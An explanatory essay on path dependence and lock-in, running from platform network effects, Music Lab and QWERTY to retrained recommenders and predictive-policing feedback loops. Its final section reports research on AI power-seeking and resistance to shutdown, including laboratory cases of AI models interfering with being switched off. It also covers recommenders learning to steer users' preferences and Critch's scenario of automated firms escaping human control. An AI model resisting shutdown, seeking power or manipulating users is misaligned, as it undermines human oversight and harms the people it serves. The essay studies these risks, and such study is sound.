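The incumbent is worth more to each user than the entrant whenever its share of users, x, is above 0.6. If everyone is on the incumbent, each user gets 15. A user who leaves alone gets only 7, although each would get 17 if everyone moved. At least 40 percent have to move together before the others gain by following. To attract users one at a time, the entrant would need a quality above 15, three times the incumbent's.

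Suppose that each user also loses 2 points by switching. The incumbent then keeps its users while its share is above 0.5, so half of them must move together. If everyone moved, each user would get 17 − 2 = 15 points, the same as they have now, so they lose nothing by staying even though the incumbent is still the worse service.

Interoperability lets users of one service reach users of the other. If it is complete, both services provide the full network benefit of 10, so the incumbent is worth 15 and the entrant 17, whatever their shares. Without a switching cost, each user of the incumbent then gains by switching, even if no one else does.

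| Conditions | Share that must move together |
| --- | --- |
| No interoperability, no switching cost | 40% |
| No interoperability, switching cost of 2 | 50% |
| Half the network benefit carries across, no switching cost | 30% |
| Full interoperability, no switching cost | None |

With these numbers, partial interoperability removes the coordination problem once more than 80 percent of the network benefit carries across. But it leaves the switching cost in place, and a cost of 2 would cancel the entrant's whole advantage. Someone who can use both services at once has less need of interoperability or easier switching. How people behave when switching becomes easier, and what real interoperability rules achieve, are empirical questions.

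### Eight versions of the same music chart

Path dependence is hard to demonstrate in a real market because there is only one history to observe. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running several copies of the same market. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site popular with American teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an "independent" group that could not see other people's choices. The rest went into one of eight separate copies, or "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads. In each of two experiments, each world had about 700 participants and the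 independent group had about 1,400.

The experiments differed in how prominently they displayed popularity. The first showed the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. The second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants' chance of listening to the most downloaded song at the time was about 20 percent with the grid and almost 50 percent with the ranked column.

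Visible popularity made success more unequal. On the Gini index, 0 means all songs have equal shares of the downloads, and values near 1 mean one song has almost all of them. The independent group in the ranked experiment scored about 0.19, compared with 0.28 to 0.42 for the grid worlds and 0.45 to 0.56 for the ranked worlds. Success also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. This variation was about 50 percent larger in the ranked worlds than in the grid worlds, but Salganik and Watts note that the increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

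Quality still affected success. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Averaged over the eight worlds, the songs' ranks in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Chance therefore had a large influence on a song's success in any one world, but much less on its average success.

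The feedback seems to have worked mainly through attention. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data and found that other people's choices affected which songs participants sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A third experiment fits this account: its 2,930 mostly older participants each listened to about twice as many songs, and success appeared to vary less between worlds, perhaps because good songs were less likely to go unheard.

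Music Lab is good evidence of path dependence but weaker evidence of lock-in, because no song came close to taking a whole market and the experiments did not test whether a leader could be dislodged. Salganik and Watts came closer to such a test in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They showed some of their 12,207 participants an inverted ranking, in which the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the inversion did not last for the market as a whole, partly because the best songs recovered.

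Early praise may also have a more lasting effect than early criticism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a website similar to Reddit. Comments that started with an artificial positive vote attracted more positive votes. An artificial negative vote attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive ones to cancel its effect.

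### Is costly lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis deny that history often traps people in bad outcomes. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their argument published in the magazine *Reason*, accepts that the past influences the future but describes the idea as not very novel. They object to the stronger claim that markets get locked in to choices that are no longer appropriate.

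"The Fable of the Keys", published by Liebowitz and Margolis in 1990, disputed the story that typists are locked in to an inferior keyboard. It argued that the Navy experiments did not compare similar groups of typists fairly, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably run them. It gave more weight to a 1956 study that Earle Strong conducted for the US General Services Administration. Ten typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then received further training, the QWERTY group improved more. Ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at a few percent at most. Liebowitz and Margolis also noted that QWERTY had prevailed over many competing machines, some of which did well in typing contests. Dvorak's supporters have questioned Strong's impartiality, but the evidence that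 QWERTY is much worse is thin. The layout still owes its form to the type bars of the 1870s, so it remains an example of path dependence even if it does little harm.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Early events shape the outcome, but nobody loses by it | A country drives on the left and would do as well on the right |
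| Second | People regret the outcome and would find it costly to change, but chose sensibly given what they knew | A firm buys software whose maker later goes bankrupt |
| Third | The outcome is worse than an alternative that some feasible arrangement could have secured | Users stay on a worse platform although they know of a better one and could cheaply agree to move |

Only third-degree path dependence means that the market has failed. Margolis and Liebowitz (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, argue that it requires highly restrictive and implausible assumptions. They use the example of video recorders, where VHS overtook Betamax despite starting later, which they attribute to its longer recording time. In a later survey, *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of inferior lock-in in private markets had no empirical support. They added that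 less was known about lock-in outside markets, which matters when extending the idea to laws or values.

Their main theoretical reason is that a better alternative gives someone a chance to profit by breaking the lock-in. In the two-platform example without switching costs, the entrant would have to pay the first user just over 8 points to move. The required payment falls to zero as the entrant's share approaches 40 percent, and the payments total about 1.6 points per person in the population. Moving everyone creates a gain of 2 points per person, so an entrant that could later collect this gain in fees would more than recover its costs. It might spend even less by promising refunds if too few people joined.

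This argument is strong where the better alternative has a rich owner and the incumbent does not react. It is much weaker for an open standard, which nobody owns, or where the incumbent can cut its prices or block the tools people use to move their data. Liebowitz and Margolis also define the third degree narrowly. If users have no feasible way to coordinate, their position does not count as inefficient, even though each of them is still 2 points worse off than they could be. A new law may create a way to coordinate, so a market that was beyond remedy can become remediable.

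David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that the critics had presumed policy conclusions that do not generally follow from path dependence. He regarded path dependence as a property of how a process unfolds, whose outcome can be efficient or inefficient. He did not think it justified governments in picking winners, but he thought they should often try to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would. Arthur had written in 1983 that it remained to be shown whether his results applied to the actual economy.

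The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a later account of his work, cites Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista as examples of markets that a company can lock in partly by chance. These examples are awkward because Myspace and AltaVista were well established before the companies that beat them, so an early lead was not decisive. Perhaps the newcomers were much better, or the market was growing so fast that most users had not yet chosen. If either is true, a large market share is poor evidence of lock-in unless one also knows how many people would have to move and how hard moving would be.

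### Distinguishing a trap from a thermostat

After a small intervention, path dependence can look just like homeostasis. If a campaign persuades 20 percent of the incumbent's users in the two-platform example to try the better service, they get a payoff of 9 there but could get 13 by going back, so they go back. The incumbent's share drops to 80 percent and then returns to 100, as though something were regulating it. In the model, the share recovers only because people want to be where the others are; there is no target share and no mechanism that corrects deviations from one.

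A larger push can distinguish path dependence from homeostasis. If the campaign moves 45 percent of users at once, the entrant is worth 11.5 and the incumbent 10.5, so the rest follow. The change lasts after the campaign ends, and reversing it would require 60 percent of users to move back together. In a homeostatic system, the variable would return once the push stopped, as long as the corrector and its target were intact.

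The timing of a campaign to get users to switch also matters more in a path-dependent system. A campaign that moves 10 percent of users each year for four years has no lasting effect if each year's group returns before the next one leaves, whereas moving slightly more than 40 percent in the same week changes the market permanently. This favours interventions that help people move together, such as an agreement among schools or employers to change services on the same date.

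The same platform may have both kinds of loop. A video service might keep its users through network effects while its software ranks videos to maintain their viewing time. If a rival ranked videos by the same measure, moving everyone to it would break the lock-in without reducing viewing.

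## Algorithms that retrain on the behaviour they influence

When a video feed's software learns from viewing that its own rankings influenced, each prediction affects the data used to make the next one. Such a loop can return a system to its old state even if the system has no target or network effect.

Economists worried about such loops long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and change the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a party's vote share depends on the share a pollster predicts, and never jumps as the prediction changes. If predicting 0 percent leads to a result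 above 0, and predicting 100 percent leads to one below 100, then some prediction in between must equal the result it produces.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought this idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Some are self-fulfilling. For example, a bank may charge a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes default more likely. Others are self-negating, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet and sends enough drivers there to fill it.

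### When retraining settles down

The framework starts with a distribution map, which links each possible model to the data that would result from using it. The map's sensitivity, ε, limits this effect: the data shift by at most ε units for each unit of change in the model. The shift is the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In repeated retraining, the owner deploys a model, collects the resulting data, picks the model with the lowest average error on those data, and starts again.

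A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. An owner can check for stability using current data. Checking for optimality is much harder because it depends on how people would react to models the owner has never deployed.

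Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, under three conditions:

1. The error measure is strongly convex, with strength γ. Plotted against the model's settings, the error forms a bowl that curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so there is one best model and no flat floor.
2. The error measure is smooth, with constant β. A small change in the data or the settings can change the slope of the bowl by at most β times as much.
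3. The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β. People's reactions to the model are weak compared with how firmly the data pin down the best model.

Under these conditions, each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. Two platforms that started with very different models would therefore end up with the same one. This rules out the path dependence in Arthur's queue of buyers. If a platform's early history did shape its present model, at least one of the conditions must have failed.

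### Resetting the model and changing its surroundings

In the simplest example, the model is a single number, such as predicted minutes of viewing. Average behaviour is 10 plus 0.5 times the model's last output, and retraining sets the next output to that average. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity has to be below 1, and here it is 0.5.

In a simple example, average behaviour is 10 plus half the model's output, and each retrained model outputs the average behaviour in its training data. The stable output is 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If someone resets the output to 10 by hand, behaviour averages 15, so the next model outputs 15, and the ones after that output 17.5 and 18.75. Retraining undoes the reset without anyone defending the old model. But if something outside the model raises the constant from 10 to 12, the stable output rises from 20 to 24, so the feedback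 doubles the effect of the change.

The strength and direction of the feedback determine how the system responds:

| Feedback per unit of output | Stable output | Stable output if the 10 becomes 12 | After a reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 | 24 | Half of the gap closes each round |
| 0.9 | 100 | 120 | A tenth of the gap closes each round |
| −0.5 | 6.7 | 8 | The output returns, overshooting each time |
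| 1.2 | None that retraining reaches | None that retraining reaches | The output grows without limit |

The self-reinforcing feedback in the first two rows enlarges outside changes, while the self-negating feedback in the third row shrinks them, so a change of 2 moves the output by only 1.3. Strong self-reinforcing feedback also slows the output's return to its earlier level, which makes the delay easier to mistake for hysteresis.

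As in Daisyworld, there is no target to change, so a reformer who wants an output other than 20 must change what the output depends on. For example, showing long predictions less prominently might reduce the feedback from 0.5 to 0.2, which would lower the stable output to 12.5. If the platform went back to the old display rule, the output would climb through 16.25 and 18.1 towards 20.

Real people may not return so readily. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic framework has no memory, so the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. The calculation therefore leaves out viewers who lost the habit of watching during the reset or left for a rival. The example also assumes that the owner keeps retraining, but a recommender in the "inaction zone" of Luo and colleagues' model might keep the reset value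 for some time.

### Stable models can be bad ones

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 77 percent chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 77 percent of the time. The optimal model predicts 90 percent, which raises the actual rate of heads to 80 percent. Its prediction is too high, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 instead of 0.179) because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

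Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and contrast it with learning, in which a model fits people as they are. The "optimal" model is therefore the one with the lowest error for its owner. If the coins were viewers, that model would reduce its error partly by making their choices more predictable, which they might not welcome. Whether software learns to do this is a separate question.

The gap can be far larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example that meets every condition of the convergence theorem, yet retraining leads to the worst available model. In a version with simple numbers, the model θ is a number between −10 and 10, using it produces data z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz, where lower is better.

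Suppose the owner starts with θ = 10, one of the two best models, which has a loss of −25. Using it produces data of 7.5. On those data a model of 7.5 would have a loss of −28.1, so retraining selects it. Once the owner deploys it, however, the data move to 5.6 and its loss is −14.1. Each later round also fits the model to data that change once it is deployed, so the model drifts towards 0, where the loss is 0 and every other model in the range would do better.

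Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models must lie within a certain distance of each other, and that this distance shrinks as the sensitivity falls. In this example the distance is 15, but every model is within 10 of the stable one, so the bound excludes none of them. Widening the range of models can make the loss from settling at 0 arbitrarily large. Miller and colleagues' example is artificial, so it isn't evidence of how often real platforms settle on bad models. It does show that a feed isn't necessarily serving its owner well just because years of retraining no longer change it.

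### When the conditions fail

If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. In an extreme case, this could happen at a school that helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating is low, if students graduate only when they get help. After a prediction of 0, everyone gets help and graduates, so the next model predicts 1. Then nobody gets help or graduates, and the model goes back to 0. Real cutoffs have milder effects, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the likelihood of graduating jumps at the point where help begins.

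Retraining can fail to settle even when behaviour reacts only weakly to the model, if the error measure is a straight slope instead of a bowl. The best model then always lies at one end of the range, and in another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, retraining flips it between the two ends however weak the reaction is.

With a self-fulfilling cutoff, a large enough reset can last, whereas retraining undid every reset in the earlier example. Suppose a platform promotes any video with predicted viewing of at least 15 minutes, and that promoted videos average 20 minutes while the others average 10. Both 20 and 10 are then stable predictions for the same video. If someone resets the prediction from 20 to 16, the platform still promotes the video and the next retraining restores 20. If they reset it to 10, the platform stops promoting the video and the prediction stays at 10. This is similar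 to the two-platform example, where the change lasted if enough users moved at once.

Farina and Perdomo found a way to guarantee stability without assuming anything about how people react, by letting the owner use a mixture of models. In the school example, no single prediction is stable, but alternating between 0.49 and 0.51 is almost stable, because it gets an average squared error of 0.26 on the resulting data and the best single prediction for that data, 0.5, would get 0.25. They proved that a mixture of the models produced by any "no-regret" method is also almost stable. A no-regret method is one whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, qualifies when the error measure is convex.

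Farina and Perdomo may be right to conclude that ordinary training methods tend to prevent runaway loops, but stability of a mixture is a weak property. It holds on average over all the models used, and each model may differ considerably from the next, so people on the platform might never see a steady state. The proof also doesn't establish whether the mixture is any good. Competition may also undermine stability. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, reports that systems in which several learners influence one another's data can become unstable or even chaotic.

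### Can a weak signal survive strong feedback?

The convergence theorem covers platforms with limited influence, yet on a large feed the ranking may affect viewing more than a video's merits do. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining can recover the merits even then. He assumes that each outcome is partly a "stable signal", which doesn't depend on the model, and partly an effect of the model's last prediction. The owner also penalises large predictions, a common practice called regularisation. With feedback of strength β (a different β from the smoothness constant above) and a penalty δ, each retraining gives:

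new prediction = (stable signal + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

Subtracting the long-run prediction from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance from that prediction by β/(1 + δ). A large enough penalty makes this fraction less than 1, however strong the feedback.

Suppose video A has a signal of 3, video B has a signal of 1, the feedback is 2, and the first model wrongly predicts 0 for A and 4 for B.

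| Retraining | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, penalty of 3 | B, penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1st | 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 2nd | 9 | 19 | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| 3rd | 21 | 39 | 1.31 | 0.94 |
| Long run | Grows without limit | Grows without limit, always ahead of A | 1.5 | 0.5 |

B keeps its undeserved lead for ever without the penalty, but A overtakes it at the third retraining when the penalty is applied. The final predictions are only half as large as the true signals, but they are in the right order, which is what matters for a ranking. Hardt shows that rescaling the predictions to a constant overall size after each round also works, for self-reinforcing feedback of any strength. By his reckoning, if clicks depend 90 percent on display ranking and 10 percent on quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality.

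An observer can use the same equations to predict where retraining will settle. In the earlier example, the outputs 10, 15 and 17.5 rise by 5 and then by 2.5, so the feedback is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The part of behaviour that doesn't depend on the model is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the stable output is 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. An auditor with access to three successive models could in principle do this for a real platform, but the method fails if the surroundings change in the meantime.

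Hardt offers proofs but no experiments, and the optimistic reading depends heavily on his assumptions. If feedback varies from video to video, retraining can even rank the videos in the wrong order. With no penalty, a video with a signal of 3 and feedback of 0.2 settles at 3.75, while one with a signal of 2 and feedback of 0.6 settles at 5. The stable signal may also include things other than quality. If lurid thumbnails attract viewers whatever the model does, they are part of the signal, and retraining will preserve the advantage they give.

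Old data can also slow the correction. Hardt applies his argument to language models trained partly on text generated by earlier models. If a fifth of the data in each round is fresh, high-quality text and the developer discards everything older, the remaining error shrinks by a fifth every round. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds new data in the same proportions, halving the error eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds as have already passed. A platform that trains on its whole history might respond to a reform just as slowly.

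### Data that censor themselves

Hardt's result also requires that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. If a model rates a video so low that nobody sees it, the video produces no evidence that the rating was wrong, so the mistake can persist through retraining.

The best-known example is predictive policing software that sends patrols to the districts where it predicts the most crime, then retrains on the crimes those patrols discover. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign and colleagues, 2018) models this process with a variant of the Pólya urn. Each ball represents a district, a draw determines where the patrol goes, and the software adds another ball for that district only if the patrol finds crime.

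Suppose patrols find an incident on 10 percent of visits to district A and 8 percent of visits to district B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 56 percent of them to A. In Ensign and colleagues' urn model, A's share instead approaches 100 percent, because A has the higher rate and each extra visit can record more incidents, which draw more patrols. Including crimes that residents report weakens this feedback loop in the model but does not remove it.

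They fixed this by filtering the data. When A receives 80 percent of patrols, the software keeps only 20 percent of the discoveries from A and 80 percent of those from B, which cancels the difference in visits. A's share of patrols then settles at the 56 percent that the crime rates imply. The original software went wrong because it counted discoveries without allowing for how hard the police had looked. Hardt's model avoids this error because it estimates average viewing for each video, and showing a video more often doesn't in itself change its average.

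In simulations by Allison Chaney and colleagues (2018), training recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced made users' behaviour more alike without making them better off. Ray Jiang and colleagues (2019) modelled users whose interests respond to what they see, and found that those interests could drift to extremes. Recommending some items at random and steadily adding new ones slowed the drift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2023) identified consistent calibration as a condition that limits such feedback loops. It roughly means that a model's outputs keep the same proportions as the data it learned from.

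*Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (Burghardt and Lerman, 2021) tested random recommendations in a simulation with 4,000 users and 200 items. Each user's probability of choosing each item was fixed and depended partly on taste and partly on a bias towards choosing whatever the software offered. The software began with data on 0.1 percent of the possible user-item pairs. At every step it recommended one new item to each user, recorded the choices, and retrained.

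When the software always recommended the item it rated highest for each user, the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. The stronger the users' bias, the less an item's popularity after 100 steps matched what users would have chosen given every option. Mixing in some random recommendations made popularity more consistent between runs and predictions more accurate. Users had also chosen more items at any point before the end of a run, because the software had learned their tastes better and offered them what they liked sooner.

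Burghardt and Lerman use "instability" to mean sensitivity to the starting data, which is closer to path dependence than to a failure to settle. Their simulation can't show lock-in because the software eventually recommends every item to every user exactly once, so an early mistake only delays an item's success. A real feed has far more videos than anyone could watch, so a neglected one may never be recommended. The simulated users also have fixed tastes and choose the same way whatever order the items come in.

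A more recent position paper, *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026), goes further and describes recommender loops as inherently unpredictable, with small early differences growing into large and irreversible ones. Lerman relies on Music Lab, where songs' success did vary between worlds. But irreversibility is a stronger claim, and the best songs partly recovered even after Salganik and Watts inverted the rankings.

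Lerman and Hardt disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what the software keeps learning. Early errors should fade if neglected items keep getting some exposure and the owner limits how much the software learns from behaviour its own predictions influenced, but they may last indefinitely if that exposure stops. A platform could test which view is closer to the truth by showing a random sample of its neglected videos to a random sample of users for a few weeks, then checking whether the videos that did well kept their new audience after the trial ended.

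## Do optimising systems entrench themselves?

In the retraining models, a feed can return to its old state even though nothing in it aims to. Many writers on AI safety make the stronger claim that a system that pursues a goal tends to become hard to stop or alter. They have at least four reasons. Recovering from disturbances may be part of what optimising means. Staying in operation may help a system reach almost any goal. Competition may remove the systems that are easy to stop or alter. People who gain from a system may defend it. Each argument could hold without the others, and they call for different remedies.

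### Recovery as part of the definition

In *The ground of optimization*, the AI researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances on the way. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint qualifies, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders will rebuild it. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

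Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone changes x to 5 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 4.54 and later steps bring it down to 1.414. Not every first guess works, although Flint writes that any number will do. With his settings, a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 100 makes each correction overshoot, so the numbers grow without limit. These failures fit his broader point that every optimising system has a boundary beyond which it no longer moves toward its target.

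The definition doesn't imply that the system resists a change of target. If someone replaces the 2 in the formula with a 3, the program heads for 1.732 just as reliably. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change can make it optimise for something else. He imagines a robot that moves a ball to the bottom of a valley. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would stop it rolling, so the ball reaches the bottom despite more kinds of disturbance than under gravity alone. Yet flipping a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. A tree is harder to retarget, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

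A platform's owner can edit the measure that its ranking model maximises. A regulator who limits notifications changes only the conditions in which the model operates and leaves that measure in place. The company around the model may be harder to redirect. If viewing time also determines staff bonuses, advertising contracts and which new features are kept, then editing the ranking formula removes only one of the incentives to increase viewing, and the rest of the company may push it back up.

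### Staying in operation as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. For example, a program that schedules deliveries to save fuel can't save any once someone switches it off. If engineers changed its goal to minimising delivery times, it would use more fuel, so the change counts as a loss by its present goal. The argument applies only if the program can represent its own replacement, takes into account what happens afterwards, and can act to prevent the replacement.

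*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of this argument into a theorem. In a small example, an agent stands between two corridors. The left one leads to one room and the right one to three, and the agent stays forever in the room it chooses. Each room gives a fixed daily reward. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to have the highest, so going right is best for three quarters of possible goals.

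The theorem does not depend on random draws. The rewards 9, 6, 4 and 1 can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The 9 falls in the left-hand room in 6 of these and in one of the right-hand rooms in the other 18. The proportions are the same for any four different numbers, and this is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour going right. More generally, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

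Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the best reward an agent can obtain, averaged over those goals. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this average is 0.5 when the agent can reach only one state and 0.75 when it can choose among three. Shutdown reduces power because the agent can't reach any other state from it. In Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's normal score.

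This result holds for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. A completely short-sighted agent would compare only the rewards in the two corridors. If those rewards were also drawn independently from one distribution, it would be as likely to go left as right. A recommender that predicts only the next click is closer to the short-sighted agent.

Counting arrangements also treats each one as equally likely, but designers don't choose goals at random. If a designer deliberately puts the 9 in the left-hand room, it doesn't matter that 18 other arrangements would have favoured going right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals, but they suspect that goals which avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

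"Instrumental Divergence", by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, examines which choices an agent would tend to make if its desires were random. It finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and keep more choices open later. It finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. The bias towards preserving desires matters most here, because it would work against a change of target. But an average tendency across random goals is weak evidence of how a particular recommender with a known goal will behave.

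The largest gap is between the best possible policy and the one training produces. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, describes a related result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, that decision-makers also tend to move towards states with more options if someone can redirect them across a family of goals. Retargetability, the property that lets an owner redirect a system, therefore also brings the system within the scope of this result.

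However, *The Veto Variable* also reports Turner's warning that trained policies do not optimise reward, and it leaves open whether the most advanced AI models represent shutdown as undesirable. In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to switch them off. An ordinary recommender has far fewer means of doing so. The lists of videos it outputs cannot stop an engineer from installing a different model, but they can change its users.

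### Making users easier to predict

A recommender can reduce its error by making people more predictable, as the earlier coin example showed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when software learns to do this. They distinguish incentives that exist from those a learning method can detect. For example, a recommender might predict more accurately if certain users left, but it would not learn to drive them away if its learning method never detected the recommender's effect on who uses the service.

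In one of their tests, a learner forecasts two random numbers whose average is zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. If both normally have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round, while forecasting just over 0.5 for one of them every time gives about 1.25. This strategy raises the error by 0.25 in the current round and reduces it only in the next, so training that adjusts each forecast to the current round's error does not produce it.

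In another test, an agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. An agent that maximises only its current reward should defect every time, although always cooperating would earn more.

Ordinary learners almost always behaved as their designers intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of success stayed the same, but the learners often sacrificed immediate results for later ones, especially in large populations. One explanation is that selection was based on results over several rounds. Another is that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so is already benefiting. The second explanation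 could account for why selection after every round also had an effect. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without selection. Training a system on immediate reward alone therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act short-sightedly.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. This guaranteed some change in users, and the experiment tested whether selection would add to it. Over 20 trials, selection made predictions accurate sooner, sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users, and moved interests further overall. It increased these shifts only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, and below that level it produced less change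 than ordinary training did.

Large platforms have a similar selection loop in their trials of new features. Even if the ranking model is optimised only for the next click, these trials could favour versions that change users in ways that improve later results. This applies only to results that appear before the trial ends, and a toy simulation can't show how large the effect would be on a real platform.

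Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's behaviour went to another. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. A platform could try something similar by moving users between versions during a trial, but the weak result in the news simulation is a reason to doubt that it would work.

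Later studies also used simulated users. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reported in 2021 that a recommender trained by Q-learning learned to polarise its users early, which made its later recommendations more reliably successful. Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that designers estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences before using it, and penalise changes outside a range they consider safe. Changing users leads to entrenchment only if it makes them harder to serve with a different system, so that a replacement performs worse than it would have before the change.

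### Competition as a filter

Competition could favour resistance to change even if no system had an incentive to resist. In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that customers and investors favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability depends on routines that stay much the same, which makes an organisation's core slow and risky to change. The organisations that survive therefore tend to resist change. Hannan and Freeman expected this resistance to grow with age, and expected attempts at fundamental change to increase the risk of failure, at least for a while.

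In 1993, Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett published evidence for part of this theory from the history of Finnish newspapers. Major changes made a newspaper more likely to close, although the danger declined with time. Studying only the platforms that exist today could therefore exaggerate how much platforms resist change, because it leaves out those that changed and failed.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who also worked on the power-seeking theorem, attributes resistance to change to the process that connects organisations. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that continue in much the same way whoever carries out the individual steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up. People at the front and back may swap places without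 changing the destination. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

Critch's larger example is a fictional "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and need people less and less. By the time people want to stop them, they can't, and the companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate so that they can keep up with the companies and retain them as customers. All three versions end the same way because competition acts as a control loop that favours faster production, regardless of who automates first.

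Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, commented as tkgilbert that it applies where a market's structure explains behaviour better than individual firms' decisions do. He thought it might provide new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. Critch doesn't think all such processes are harmful, and he supports competition among providers of regulation as a way for regulation to keep up with technology.

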